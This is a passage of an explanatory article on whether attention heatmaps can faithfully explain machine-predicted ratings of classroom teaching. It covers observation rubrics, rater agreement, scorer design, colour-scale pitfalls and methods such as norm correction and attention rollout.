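# Attention heatmaps as explanations of automated classroom scores

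## How classroom talk becomes a score, and why a heatmap was proposed

An attention heatmap shades each word or sentence of a text according to how much weight a neural network placed on it, with darker shading for more weight. In research on teaching, the text is a lesson transcript. Several groups have built models that use such transcripts to predict the rating a trained observer would give the teaching. A teacher who receives a 2 out of 4 for questioning cannot tell from the number which questions fell short, so one of these groups has suggested shading the transcript to provide that information. Judging this suggestion requires knowing what the score stands for, which depends on how observers rate lessons.

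### Observation protocols

An observation protocol is a rubric that trained observers use to rate teaching. One of the best known, the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), covers three domains: emotional support, classroom organisation and instructional support. Each domain is divided into dimensions, and the pre-kindergarten version has ten in total. Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied this version to kindergartens in Hong Kong in *I Code or AI Code*. Observers score each dimension from 1 (low) to 7 (high). On Quality of Feedback, for example, a 1 or 2 means that useful feedback to students was rare or absent, a 3 to 5 means that it was moderate or uneven, and a 6 or 7 means that it was good throughout.

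Each score belongs to a segment, usually 15 or 16 minutes of a lesson. Live visits can differ slightly. The Tennessee Department of Education's *Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS®) Basic Overview* tells teachers to expect three 20-minute cycles in one day, with an observer who sits in the background and scores between cycles. To become certified, observers take a training course and pass a reliability exam, and they must recertify every year, according to Teachstone's *CLASS® Observation Training*. Some of this effort is justified because the ratings have consequences for teachers. American schools use them for evaluation as well as coaching, according to Hardy (2025) in *All that Glitters*.

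The second protocol that matters here comes from Global Teaching InSights, a video study by the OECD in eight countries and economies, with about 700 teachers and 17,500 students by the count in AERA's *The Global Teaching InSights Video Study*. Every class was learning quadratic equations, so that differences in topic would not masquerade as differences in teaching. Observers paused the video every 16 minutes and rated components of teaching, such as Questioning or Explanations, from 1 to 4. Hou, Fütterer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices*, set out the rules for Questioning, which come down to this:

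| Score | Questions that characterise the segment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recall, yes/no answers, definitions |
| 2 | Mostly the same, with some that call for explaining, classifying or applying a rule |
| 3 | Mostly explaining, classifying or applying, with a few recall questions and perhaps a few that call for analysis |
| 4 | A mixture, with the emphasis on analysing, justifying or conjecturing |

The score depends on the proportions of different kinds of questions, so no single question earns a 3. A 1 depends largely on questions the teacher did not ask. Rhetorical questions do not count, so the same sentence may or may not affect the score, depending on whether the teacher left room for an answer.

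### How far trained raters agree

Observers trained on the same rubric still disagree a good deal when they rate the same lesson. In Global Teaching InSights, two observers independently rated each lesson. On average, their ratings of a component were identical in 50 to 56% of cases and no more than a point apart in 86 to 92%, according to Opfer, Bell and colleagues in the methods chapter of the OECD's report. The second figure overstates their agreement, because two people who mostly give 2s and 3s on a four-point scale will be within a point of each other whatever they see.

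A stricter measure, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), corrects for such luck:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of segments that got rating i from one rater and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each rater gave each rating as often as before but the two rated independently. The weight makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two raters each give fifty 2s and fifty 3s to a hundred segments and match on sixty. Their ratings are never more than a point apart, but they have forty mismatches where chance would produce fifty, so their QWK is 1 − 40/50, or 0.2.

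Real raters do not do much better on the harder components. In *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality*, Hou, Bühler and colleagues (2025) calculated agreement between raters for the German lessons in Global Teaching InSights. The QWK was 0.507 for Nature of Discourse, which concerns whether the teacher or the students lead the talk, but 0.228 for Questioning and 0.241 for Explanations. They suggest that hearing who controls a conversation takes less inference than judging how demanding a question is. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between low-inference and high-inference practices, and found that language models also perform worse on the high-inference ones.

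Like the German raters, raters of American mathematics lessons often disagreed. Hardy examined ratings by 63 raters who had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to calibrate. The rank correlation between raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across thirteen items. Fong and colleagues report better agreement, with weighted kappas between 0.672 and 0.861 for eight raters after two rounds of calibration. Low reliability is therefore not inevitable, but it is usual in the ratings used to train models.

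### From recording to predicted rating

A scorer, the model that turns a segment into a predicted rating, needs many rated segments to learn from. Much of the American work uses lessons from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE). *The NCTE Transcripts* (Demszky and Hill, 2022) released 1,660 transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons by 317 teachers in four school districts, recorded between 2010 and 2013. The teacher wore a lapel microphone, and a second microphone picked up the students. Teachers speak 88% of the transcribed words, and 21% of student utterances contain a gap marked as inaudible, compared with 4% of teacher utterances. The lessons have CLASS ratings and ratings on a mathematics protocol, Mathematical Quality of Instruction (the source of Hardy's thirteen items).

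Each rating is matched to its stretch of transcript only approximately. The NCTE transcripts have no timestamps, so researchers such as Wang and Demszky (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, split each one into equal portions and paired those with the ratings in order. A passage near a border may therefore be in the wrong segment. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) notes that each of the 6,005 segments it used has only one CLASS rating. These data therefore can't show how much a second rater would have disagreed.

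Hou and colleagues worked with the German part of Global Teaching InSights, where the transcripts do have timestamps and each lesson has two raters. The sample is small and somewhat select, with 50 teachers from 38 schools that volunteered, most of them in the academic track. Because of data protection rules, only 92 of the 100 recorded lessons were available. These were divided into 367 16-minute segments, and the average of the two raters' scores was treated as the correct score for each segment.

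Their scorer starts from a transcript of the recording, made by human transcribers, with each speaker labelled. A pretrained language model converts each word of the segment into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the word in its context. The scorer then averages the word vectors in each utterance to get one vector per utterance. Other pretrained models convert the audio and video into vectors in ten-second chunks. Attention layers then blend all these vectors. An attention weight is a non-negative number that sets how much of one input's vector goes into the blend, and the weights over all inputs sum to one. The layers gather a summary of the whole segment in an extra vector at the start of the sequence. Three small networks, one each for Nature of Discourse, Questioning and Explanations, use that summary to compute probabilities for the seven possible ratings, which run from 1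 to 4 in half-point steps.

Hou and colleagues trained the scorer on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, five times over, always keeping all of a teacher's segments together so that the test lessons came from unfamiliar teachers. These are the agreement figures, in QWK:

| | Nature of Discourse | Questioning | Explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between human raters | 0.507 | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.326 |
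| Scorer, text only | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.317 | 0.356 |
| Scorer, audio only | 0.465 | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.261 |
| Scorer, text and audio | 0.486 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 0.384 |

Adding video to text and audio lowered the average to 0.364. The best version reached 0.384, compared with 0.326 between raters, but this comparison favors the scorer. The raters' figure compares individual raters with one another, while the scorer's figure compares a prediction with the average of two raters. That average is a steadier target, so the same skill produces a higher number. It is fair to conclude that the scorer agrees with the ratings about as well as the raters agree with each other, which for Questioning is not very well.

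The scorer may also rank teachers by something slightly different from what the raters had in mind. Hou and colleagues correlated both sets of scores with outcomes for 958 students. Human ratings of Explanations had no significant relation to test scores (−0.058), while the predictions from text and audio had a small positive one (0.083). For Questioning, the predictions correlated at −0.162 with students' interest in mathematics and the human ratings at −0.036. All of these correlations are weak, and Hou and colleagues describe the patterns for human and predicted scores as partly similar.

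### The proposal

In the same paper's discussion of limitations and future work, Hou and colleagues name explainability as a weakness of their model. They suggest, as one remedy, visualising attention as a heatmap, which could highlight the utterances or keywords "that contribute significantly to model inferences". They expect that this could raise people's trust in the system and might give educators insights for refining their teaching. For the heatmap, they cite a 2018 software toolkit for labelling sequences of words.

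Hou and colleagues proposed the heatmap only as an idea for later work. They did not draw one for a lesson, test whether the darkest-shaded utterances had influenced the rating, or show one to a teacher, and they do not claim to have done so.

A heatmap is still appealing because the model already computes the weights, so producing the picture takes almost no extra work. A 16-minute transcript often runs to more than 4,000 words, and a teacher would welcome a guide to the ten lines worth rereading. Shading also resembles what human raters do. Observers in the German study could highlight passages in the transcript while they watched, and one who did so thoroughly for Questioning left 149 highlights in 28 segments, about five in each.

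In the table above, sound alone predicted the Nature of Discourse ratings better than words alone. This is a difficulty for the heatmap, because a shaded transcript cannot show what the best-performing scorer took from the audio.

### Four questions inside "trustworthy"

Suppose the scorer gives a teacher a 2 for Questioning, and the heatmap shades "Do you remember what we did yesterday?" darkest. Whether the teacher should trust this display depends on several questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

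The score itself may be unsound. High agreement with human raters is weaker evidence here than it seems. *All that Glitters* covers models that beat human agreement on standard measures across all the rating tasks, yet Hardy's closer tests still found spurious correlations and racial biases. Other scorers perform worse, and the fine-tuned models that Bueno and colleagues tested had about the same average error as a constant guess. The choice of statistic matters too. When Fong and colleagues had GPT-5 rate kindergarten transcripts in August 2025, its weighted kappa with the human raters over the CLASS dimensions was a respectable 0.681, but the correlations within single dimensions ranged only from 0.03 to 0.44. Much of the kappa probably came from the model placing whole dimensions at roughly the right level (nearly every classroom scores high for lack of negativity and low for concept development),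 which doesn't help distinguish one lesson from another. If the 2 is wrong, a teacher given a perfect account of how the model reached it would learn something about the model but little about the lesson.

Another question is whether the shading reflects what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and "plausibility" to mean how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The heatmap in the example is plausible because people would expect a recall question to go with a score of 2. It would be unfaithful if deleting that question and everything else in dark shade did not change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case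 when people use it to make decisions. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A head teacher with a shaded transcript in an evaluation meeting is in much the same position.

People also cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell which parts of the input had influenced the model, they would not need the explanation, and that human judgement measures plausibility instead. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested against the model. They also warn against expecting a yes-or-no answer. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail somewhere, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and purpose.

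A faithful heatmap can still highlight words that are irrelevant to the rubric. For example, a scorer might have learned that lessons with many student names in the transcript tend to get higher ratings, and the heatmap would then correctly shade the names. This would be useful to a developer, but a teacher would learn nothing about questioning, because saying names is not part of the rubric. Checking construct relevance, meaning whether the evidence a model uses is what the rubric says should count, requires people who know the rubric. Bueno and colleagues, who ranked sentences by their influence on predicted feedback scores, list this check among the things they did not do.

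Finally, the teacher has to decide whether dark shading on a recall question means "this pulled your rating down", "this was your best moment" or merely "the model gave this line a large weight". Studying whether heatmaps help teachers is worthwhile, but it would not show whether the heatmaps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and would make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its predictions.

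## From attention weights to a coloured transcript

A plain average of 200 utterance vectors gives each utterance a weight of 1/200. An attention layer instead computes unequal weights from the utterances. The number of decisions needed to draw these weights as a heatmap depends on the kind of attention the scorer uses.

### Pooling attention

The simplest kind is pooling attention, a single layer that averages the utterance vectors h₁ to hₙ into one segment vector s. The layer first computes a relevance number eᵢ for each utterance, which may be positive or negative. It then converts these numbers into weights and takes the average:

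aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

s = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. Suppose a segment has three utterances with relevance numbers 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the teacher then adds a fourth utterance with a relevance number of 2, the first utterance's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40, although nothing about that utterance has changed. Because the weights always sum to one, the average weight over 200 utterances is always 0.005, however good or bad the lesson.

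*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) set the pattern for colouring a whole document this way. Its network applies pooling attention twice, first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. It computes the relevance numbers by passing each vector through a small network and comparing the result with a "context vector", which starts out random and is learned along with the rest of the network. The training data contain only documents and their correct categories, such as the star ratings of Yelp reviews, with no labels for which sentences matter, and training adjusts the attention weights to help predict those categories.

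Yang and colleagues' heatmaps use red for the weight of each sentence and blue for the weight of each word. Multiplying a word's weight directly by its sentence's weight would make words in low-weight sentences disappear, so they multiplied by the square root of the sentence weight instead. For a word with weight 0.5 in a sentence with weight 0.04, this raises the displayed value from 0.02 to 0.10. They explain the adjustment, and it is sensible, but it means that even this early heatmap showed weights altered for legibility.

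The words that stood out, such as "delicious" and "terrible", were ones a human reader would also have picked, which makes the pictures plausible. The weights improved the predictions slightly. On six datasets, the network was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a version that gave every word and sentence equal weight. The documents were far shorter than a lesson. Reviews in one of the Yelp datasets averaged nine sentences, so an equal share of the weight was about 0.11 per sentence, more than twenty times the equal share per utterance in a segment of 200 utterances.

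### Self-attention

Hou and colleagues' scorer uses self-attention, as transformers generally do. Here every position in the transcript computes its own weighted average over all the positions. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe attention in terms of queries, keys and values. A query is a vector that represents a request for information, a key is what the layer compares the query with, and a value is what goes into the average. In self-attention, the layer uses three learned matrices to compute a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the vector at each position i. The weight that position i gives to position j, and the new vector for position i, are then:

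aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by the square root of d stabilises training, according to XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Attention Maps*. Pooling attention is the special case with a single query that stays the same for every lesson.

A transformer does this many times. Within a layer, several heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights, and the layer combines their outputs. The next layer repeats the process on the resulting vectors.

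All this produces far more numbers than a heatmap can show. In Hou and colleagues' scorer, the extra summary vector has its own position (CLS, short for "classification"), so 200 utterances give 201 positions, and one head in one layer has 201 × 201 = 40,401 weights. The natural choice is to display the summary position's row, which sets how much that position draws on each utterance. But every head in every layer has such a row. Each row also includes the weight that the summary position gives itself, and the transcript has no line to colour for that weight.

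### Choices behind the picture

Anyone who draws a heatmap from such a model has to make at least five decisions:

| Decision | Common options |
|---|---|
| Layer | The last one, or an average over several |
| Head | One head, all heads in separate pictures, or their average |
| Row | The summary position's weights, or an average over all positions |
| From words to utterances | The sum or the average of the word weights |
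| Colour | A fixed scale, or one that adapts to each transcript |

Hou and colleagues built their scorer from stacked modules. Each full module has one layer in which the text draws on the audio, one in which it draws on the video, and one self-attention layer, all with 12 heads. They tried between one and five modules and kept the number that worked best in tuning. The summary position would have 12 rows of self-attention weights for each module, or between 12 and 60 in total, and any of these rows could colour the transcript. They tuned and trained the scorer afresh in each of their five rounds of testing, so the number of rows may differ between the resulting models.

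Weights from the layers that bring in sound and images are harder to show on a transcript. These layers take their queries from the text, but their keys and values come from ten-second stretches of the recording. A 16-minute segment has 96 of these stretches, and a large weight might fall on the one from 7:10 to 7:20. A designer could use the transcript's timestamps to colour whatever people said in those ten seconds, but several people may have spoken. Hou and colleagues also say the audio might capture longer pauses after questions, which have no words to colour.

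All three ratings also share the same attention weights, because they come from the same summary vector. A teacher with a 2 for Questioning and a 3 for Explanations would get the same coloured transcript for both. Using a separate model for each rating would solve this, but it would mean training and running three models instead of one. Hou and colleagues did this as a comparison, and the separate models agreed with the human ratings slightly better on average, with a QWK of 0.404 against 0.384 for the shared model.

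Hou and colleagues also hoped that a heatmap could highlight keywords. The layers they trained cannot do this because each utterance reaches them as a single averaged vector. Word-level attention exists only inside the pretrained language model, which they left unchanged during training, so its attention weights would be the same whichever rating the scorer had learned to predict.

Other scorers keep words separate, so the designer has to combine the words' weights. Suppose each word of a 40-word explanation has a weight of 0.002 and each word of a three-word question has a weight of 0.01. Adding the weights gives the explanation 0.08 and the question 0.03, so the explanation is darker. Averaging them gives the explanation 0.002 and the question 0.01, so the question is darker.

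There is no standard way to combine attention heads and layers into a heatmap. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) call this combination a major issue in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, their review of work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models. They report that Ding and colleagues showed all eight heads of one component, while Mohammadkhani and colleagues averaged over all the decoder layers and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. Several groups averaged the heads of the last layer. Meng and colleagues displayed the last layer of a model that detects depression from health records but did not specify how they had combined its heads, so a reader could not redraw the picture from the same model.

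### How colour can exaggerate

The choice of colour scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a segment has 200 utterances whose weights are spread evenly between 0.0045 and 0.0055. These weights are nearly equal. The underlying relevance numbers differ by at most 0.2, and the ten highest-ranked utterances together receive 5.5% of the weight, compared with 5% if all the weights were equal. The table shows how dark three of the utterances would look on different scales, from 0% for white to 100% for the darkest shade.

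| Weight | Fixed scale from 0 to 1 | Divided by the largest weight | Stretched from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 (smallest) | 0.45% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.0050 (average) | 0.50% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.0055 (largest) | 0.55% | 100% | 100% |

On the fixed scale, the page looks blank. Dividing every weight by the largest makes the page dark all over. Stretching the scale so that the smallest weight is white and the largest is darkest makes a few lines stand out, and they seem to have decided the rating. All three pictures show the same weights accurately, but a teacher who saw only the last one could not tell that the model had weighted the lines almost equally.

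Software does not remove the problem. Ecosyste.ms' *TAHV* (2019) describes a small heatmap program, probably the one Hou and colleagues meant, since its developer asks users to cite the same toolkit paper that they cite. The program takes a list of words and a list of weights between 0 and 100, and colours the background of each word according to its weight. Users must first convert their weights to that range. Multiplying by 100 would turn 0.0055 into 0.55 and leave the page almost white, so users would be strongly tempted to stretch the weights further. By contrast, the text highlighter in DIANNA, a toolkit for explaining predictions, uses a fixed range from −1 to 1 by default, and attention weights this small would barely show on it.

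A stretched scale also prevents comparison between segments, because the darkest line in each segment gets the same colour whether the weights are uneven or nearly equal. A less misleading display might give each weight as a multiple of the equal share. The darkest line in the example would then be labelled "1.1 times average".

Readers may also misjudge importance when they look at the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers sentences with randomly chosen colour intensities and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Across 7,500 answers, people tended to rate short words as less important, even after allowing for the colour. Showing bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi,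 Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the colouring of adjacent words also changes how important a word seems. These experiments used single words and lay readers. But utterances vary in length far more than words do, and a long explanation in pale red may well look more important than "Why?" in dark red.

### A system for Japanese mathematics lessons

In *Visualization of the Impact of Classroom Utterances Using Generative Dialogue Models* (2023), Onishi, Shiina and Yasumori, a group in Okayama, drew pictures of this kind from real lessons. They wanted to help primary school teachers in Japan, who have little time to reflect on their teaching. They used a dialogue model, which generates the next utterance in a conversation from the preceding ones rather than rating the lesson.

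To find out which earlier utterances influenced a remark, the researchers make the model produce the remark the teacher or child actually made. They collect the attention weights between each token (a word or piece of a word) in the remark and each token in the preceding talk. They then average these weights over the tokens of the remark and over the tokens of each earlier utterance, rescale the averages to between 0 and 1, and colour the background of each utterance accordingly.

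They also tried a second measure, which does not use attention. If c is the preceding talk, x the actual remark and uᵢ one of the earlier utterances, then its influence is

DDᵢ = p(x | c) − p(x | c without uᵢ)

An utterance's leave-one-out score is the drop in the probability of the remark when the model runs without that utterance. Computing these scores takes one run with every utterance included and another for each utterance left out, whereas attention weights need only a single run.

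The two measures disagreed on the example that Onishi and colleagues discuss, a remark about how a number changes. The researchers judged that the first, second and fifth of the earlier utterances had little to do with the remark. The probability measure gave low values to all three, while attention gave a low value only to the first, so they concluded that the probability measure was probably more accurate. One example judged by the researchers themselves is weak evidence, but it shows that two reasonable ways of colouring the same conversation can highlight different lines.

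Neither picture explains a rating, because a dark line in this system means the utterance helped the model predict what somebody said next. "Turn to page 12" might be very useful for that prediction and still have no bearing on the Questioning rating.

The group has since moved to larger models. Onishi, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Impact of Classroom Speech Using a Large Language Model*, applied both measures to a language model they had fine-tuned to imitate teachers and children. 大西, 児島 and colleagues (2025), in the Japanese-language paper *Attention機構を用いた授業発話分析に基づく教員発話に対するアドバイス生成と LLMによる自動評価*, fine-tuned an open seven-billion-parameter model on 1,049 utterances from six mathematics lessons. They used its attention weights to rank how strongly nearby utterances had influenced one another, then gave the ranks to GPT-4o, which wrote advice for the teacher.

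GPT-4o also graded the advice from 1 to 6. On a teacher's influence on the children, advice from the two prompts with ranks averaged 5.8, compared with 4.8 and 4.4 for the two without. Each average covers only five pieces of advice, and the grader could see the prompt behind each one, including any ranks. No teachers rated the advice. The higher grades may therefore reflect advice that fitted its prompt well, whether or not the attention weights had identified anything real about the lesson.

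### Access to the model

The 2025 system uses an open model for the attention weights and a commercial one for the prose. This split fits a practical constraint, since commercial language model interfaces generally return the generated text, sometimes with probabilities for its words, but not the attention weights. Those weights exist only inside the model as it runs, and they are easy to get for someone who has loaded the model on their own computer. The sample code for BertViz, a program for viewing attention, retrieves them from the model's output in a single line, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

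Hou and colleagues could therefore draw a heatmap for their scorer, but Fong and colleagues could not have drawn one for the ratings they obtained from GPT-5. A school that buys its ratings through such an interface can't draw one either, but it can use what Kibria and colleagues call model-agnostic methods, which need only the inputs and outputs. For example, it could score the transcript again with some utterances removed. To get an attention heatmap, it would have to switch to a scorer whose internals it can read, and that scorer might give the lesson a different rating.

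## What an attention weight leaves out

A heatmap may mislead even if its designer has access to the weights and uses a fair colour scale. An utterance's influence on the score depends not only on its attention weight but also on what its vector contains and how the rest of the model processes that vector.

### Direction and size

The problem is easiest to see in a scorer with pooling attention and a linear final step. Such a scorer takes the segment vector s, multiplies it by a learned vector w and adds a base score b:

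score = b + w·s = b + Σ aᵢ(w·hᵢ)

Each utterance therefore contributes aᵢ(w·hᵢ), its weight times a number that can be positive or negative. Here is an invented segment on a seven-point scale, with a base score of 4:

| Utterance | Weight | w·h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open your books at page 40." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "What is this formula called?" | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| "Why does that work?" | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

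The predicted score is 4.06. A heatmap would shade the instruction about books darkest, although that instruction affects the score least. The palest line, "Why does that work?", contributes five times as much. The question about the formula's name lowers the score by as much as "Why does that work?" raises it, but attention weights are never negative, so the heatmap can't show that the effect is negative.

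These contributions add up to the score, but they do not show exactly how much the score would change if a line were removed. Without the question about the formula's name, the other two weights would grow to 0.86 and 0.14 so that they still summed to one. The score would then rise by 0.45, to 4.51, rather than by 0.30.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, mathematically analyzed a classifier with one layer of self-attention and several heads. There too, a word's influence depends on its attention weight, its value vector and the final layer together. If the final layer cancels a word's value vector, the word has no direct effect on the output, however large its weight. In one example, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence containing the words "popular" and "questionable". Attention was the only method they tried that ranked "popular"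 first. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only two, neither based on attention, showed that it counted as negative.

How often does the most heavily weighted input work against the prediction? Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a polarity test to find out. The test removes the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

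ΔC = p(prediction | full input) − p(prediction | input without its top-ranked part)

A positive weight implies that the input supported the prediction, so removing that input should lower the model's confidence. If confidence rises instead, the weight points in the wrong direction. In models with a single attention layer on top of a simpler network, this happened in 31% of cases with raw attention and 43% with random weights. In transformers the figures were 45% and 47%, so raw attention was hardly better than random weights. Those transformers answered questions about images, so their results are only indirect evidence about lesson transcripts.

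Supporting a prediction is also different from raising a rating. A recall question may make a rating of 2 more probable and a 3 less probable, which supports a prediction of 2 but lowers the rating. A teacher who sees a line in green would need to know whether the colour means that the line supports the prediction or that it raises the rating.

### Correcting for the length of the vector

One simple repair keeps the weights but takes the size of the vectors into account. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed colouring by the length, or norm, of what each input actually adds to a head's output:

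‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the vector of input j after the head's value and output transformations. They applied this to BERT, a widely used language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The vectors' lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, but in one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (the rank correlation was 0.75), while a word's rarity had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, which a heatmap of weights does not show.

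They also tested the correction on a German-to-English translation model, where human annotations show which words correspond. Matching words by the corrected values was more accurate than matching them by attention weight.

For a scorer, the correction fixes only part of the problem. If the three vectors in the classroom example had lengths of 0.1, 1 and 3, the corrected values would be 0.06, 0.30 and 0.30. The instruction about books would now correctly be the palest. But because a length has no sign, the two questions would look the same, although one lowers the score and the other raises it. The correction also leaves out w, so a long vector at right angles to w would still get a dark shade even though it contributes nothing to the score.

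### Mixing between utterances

The example assumes that each vector stands for one utterance. This is only roughly true of Hou and colleagues' scorer, because its word vectors encode context from the whole transcript before the scorer averages them. If a student answers "Because it's negative", the vectors for those words also depend on the teacher's question, so a dark shade on the answer may be due to the question.

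Later attention layers mix the utterance vectors further, with one another and with the sound recording. By the last layer, the vector at the student's answer could contain information from anywhere in the 16 minutes, including how long the class was silent.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measured this kind of mixing in 12-layer BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. The median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

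Using a learned linear transformation, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time. They also found that most of the outside information in a vector came from nearby tokens. This is mildly reassuring for a heatmap that colours whole utterances, since mixing among the words of one utterance does no harm. The vectors for a long explanation probably draw mostly on its own words, but the vector for a one-word answer has to draw on other people's, so a darkly coloured "Seven" is best read with the lines around it.

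### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that the output of an attention head often does not determine its weights. Suppose three utterances have values of 0, 1 and 2 and a head takes their weighted average. Weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 give the same average, 1, as weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The middle utterance is darkest in one heatmap and palest in the other, but the rest of the model receives the same number. Because the middle value is the average of the other two, the head can move weight from the middle utterance to the others in equal shares without changing its output.

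Attention weight can shift among positions without changing a head's output whenever the number of positions exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. Hou and colleagues' scorer divides 768 numbers among 12 heads, which would normally give each head value vectors of 64 numbers. With the 201 positions of a 200-utterance segment, one head's weights could change in at least 201 − 64 − 1 = 136 independent directions without changing its output. Simple pooling attention over 200 vectors of 768 numbers usually avoids this problem, because its vectors are longer than the list of utterances.

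Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer. Effective attention can be negative, but the sign describes how the head combines its inputs, so a negative value does not mean that an utterance lowered the rating.

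The proof does not show that a model could have arrived at all these other weights. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which limits the combinations it can produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes this objection and finds that the size of the key vectors matters a great deal. Researchers have also tested the question by changing the weights of trained models, and these tests became central to the dispute over attention as explanation.

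### Tracing weights back through the layers

Two other methods try to undo the mixing by following the weights from the last layer back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call them attention rollout and attention flow. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer. They then allow for the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to its new one, by mixing the attention matrix W equally with the identity matrix I:

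A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the proportions along every path from the summary position to an utterance and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices of all the layers. Here is a small case with two layers and two utterances, after the adjustment for the residual connection:

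| Position and layer | From summary | From utterance 1 | From utterance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Utterance 1, layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utterance 2, layer 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Summary, layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In layer 2, the summary position gives utterance 2 four times as much weight as utterance 1, and a heatmap of that layer would show this. But the vector for utterance 2 already contains a good deal of utterance 1. Rollout gives utterance 1 a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36 and utterance 2 a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.34, so a rollout heatmap would shade the two lines almost equally.

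Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between the summary position and each utterance. The narrowest pipe limits each path, so a path's contribution does not shrink just because the path is long, whereas multiplying the numbers, as rollout does, shrinks it with each step. Flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

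They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each word, they measured how much the prediction changed when they blanked the word out, then correlated these effects with the weights of the summary position. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement did not carry over to a pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 with input gradients as the measure of importance.

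*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) also found little agreement between rollout and five other explanation methods on a pretrained transformer, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. This is weak evidence against rollout, since the other methods agreed even less with one another (0.11).

The more serious objection is that rollout uses the attention weights and the residual connection but ignores the value vectors, the other layers inside the transformer and the final networks that produce the ratings. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to transformers that, like a scorer, predict a single number, and cautions that the result describes propagation through attention rather than exactly how the model's internal vectors change. To use rollout on Hou and colleagues' scorer, a designer would also have to extend it to the layers that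 bring in sound and trace the weights inside the pretrained text model, where much of the mixing happens before the scorer's own layers begin.

### Weighting by the gradient

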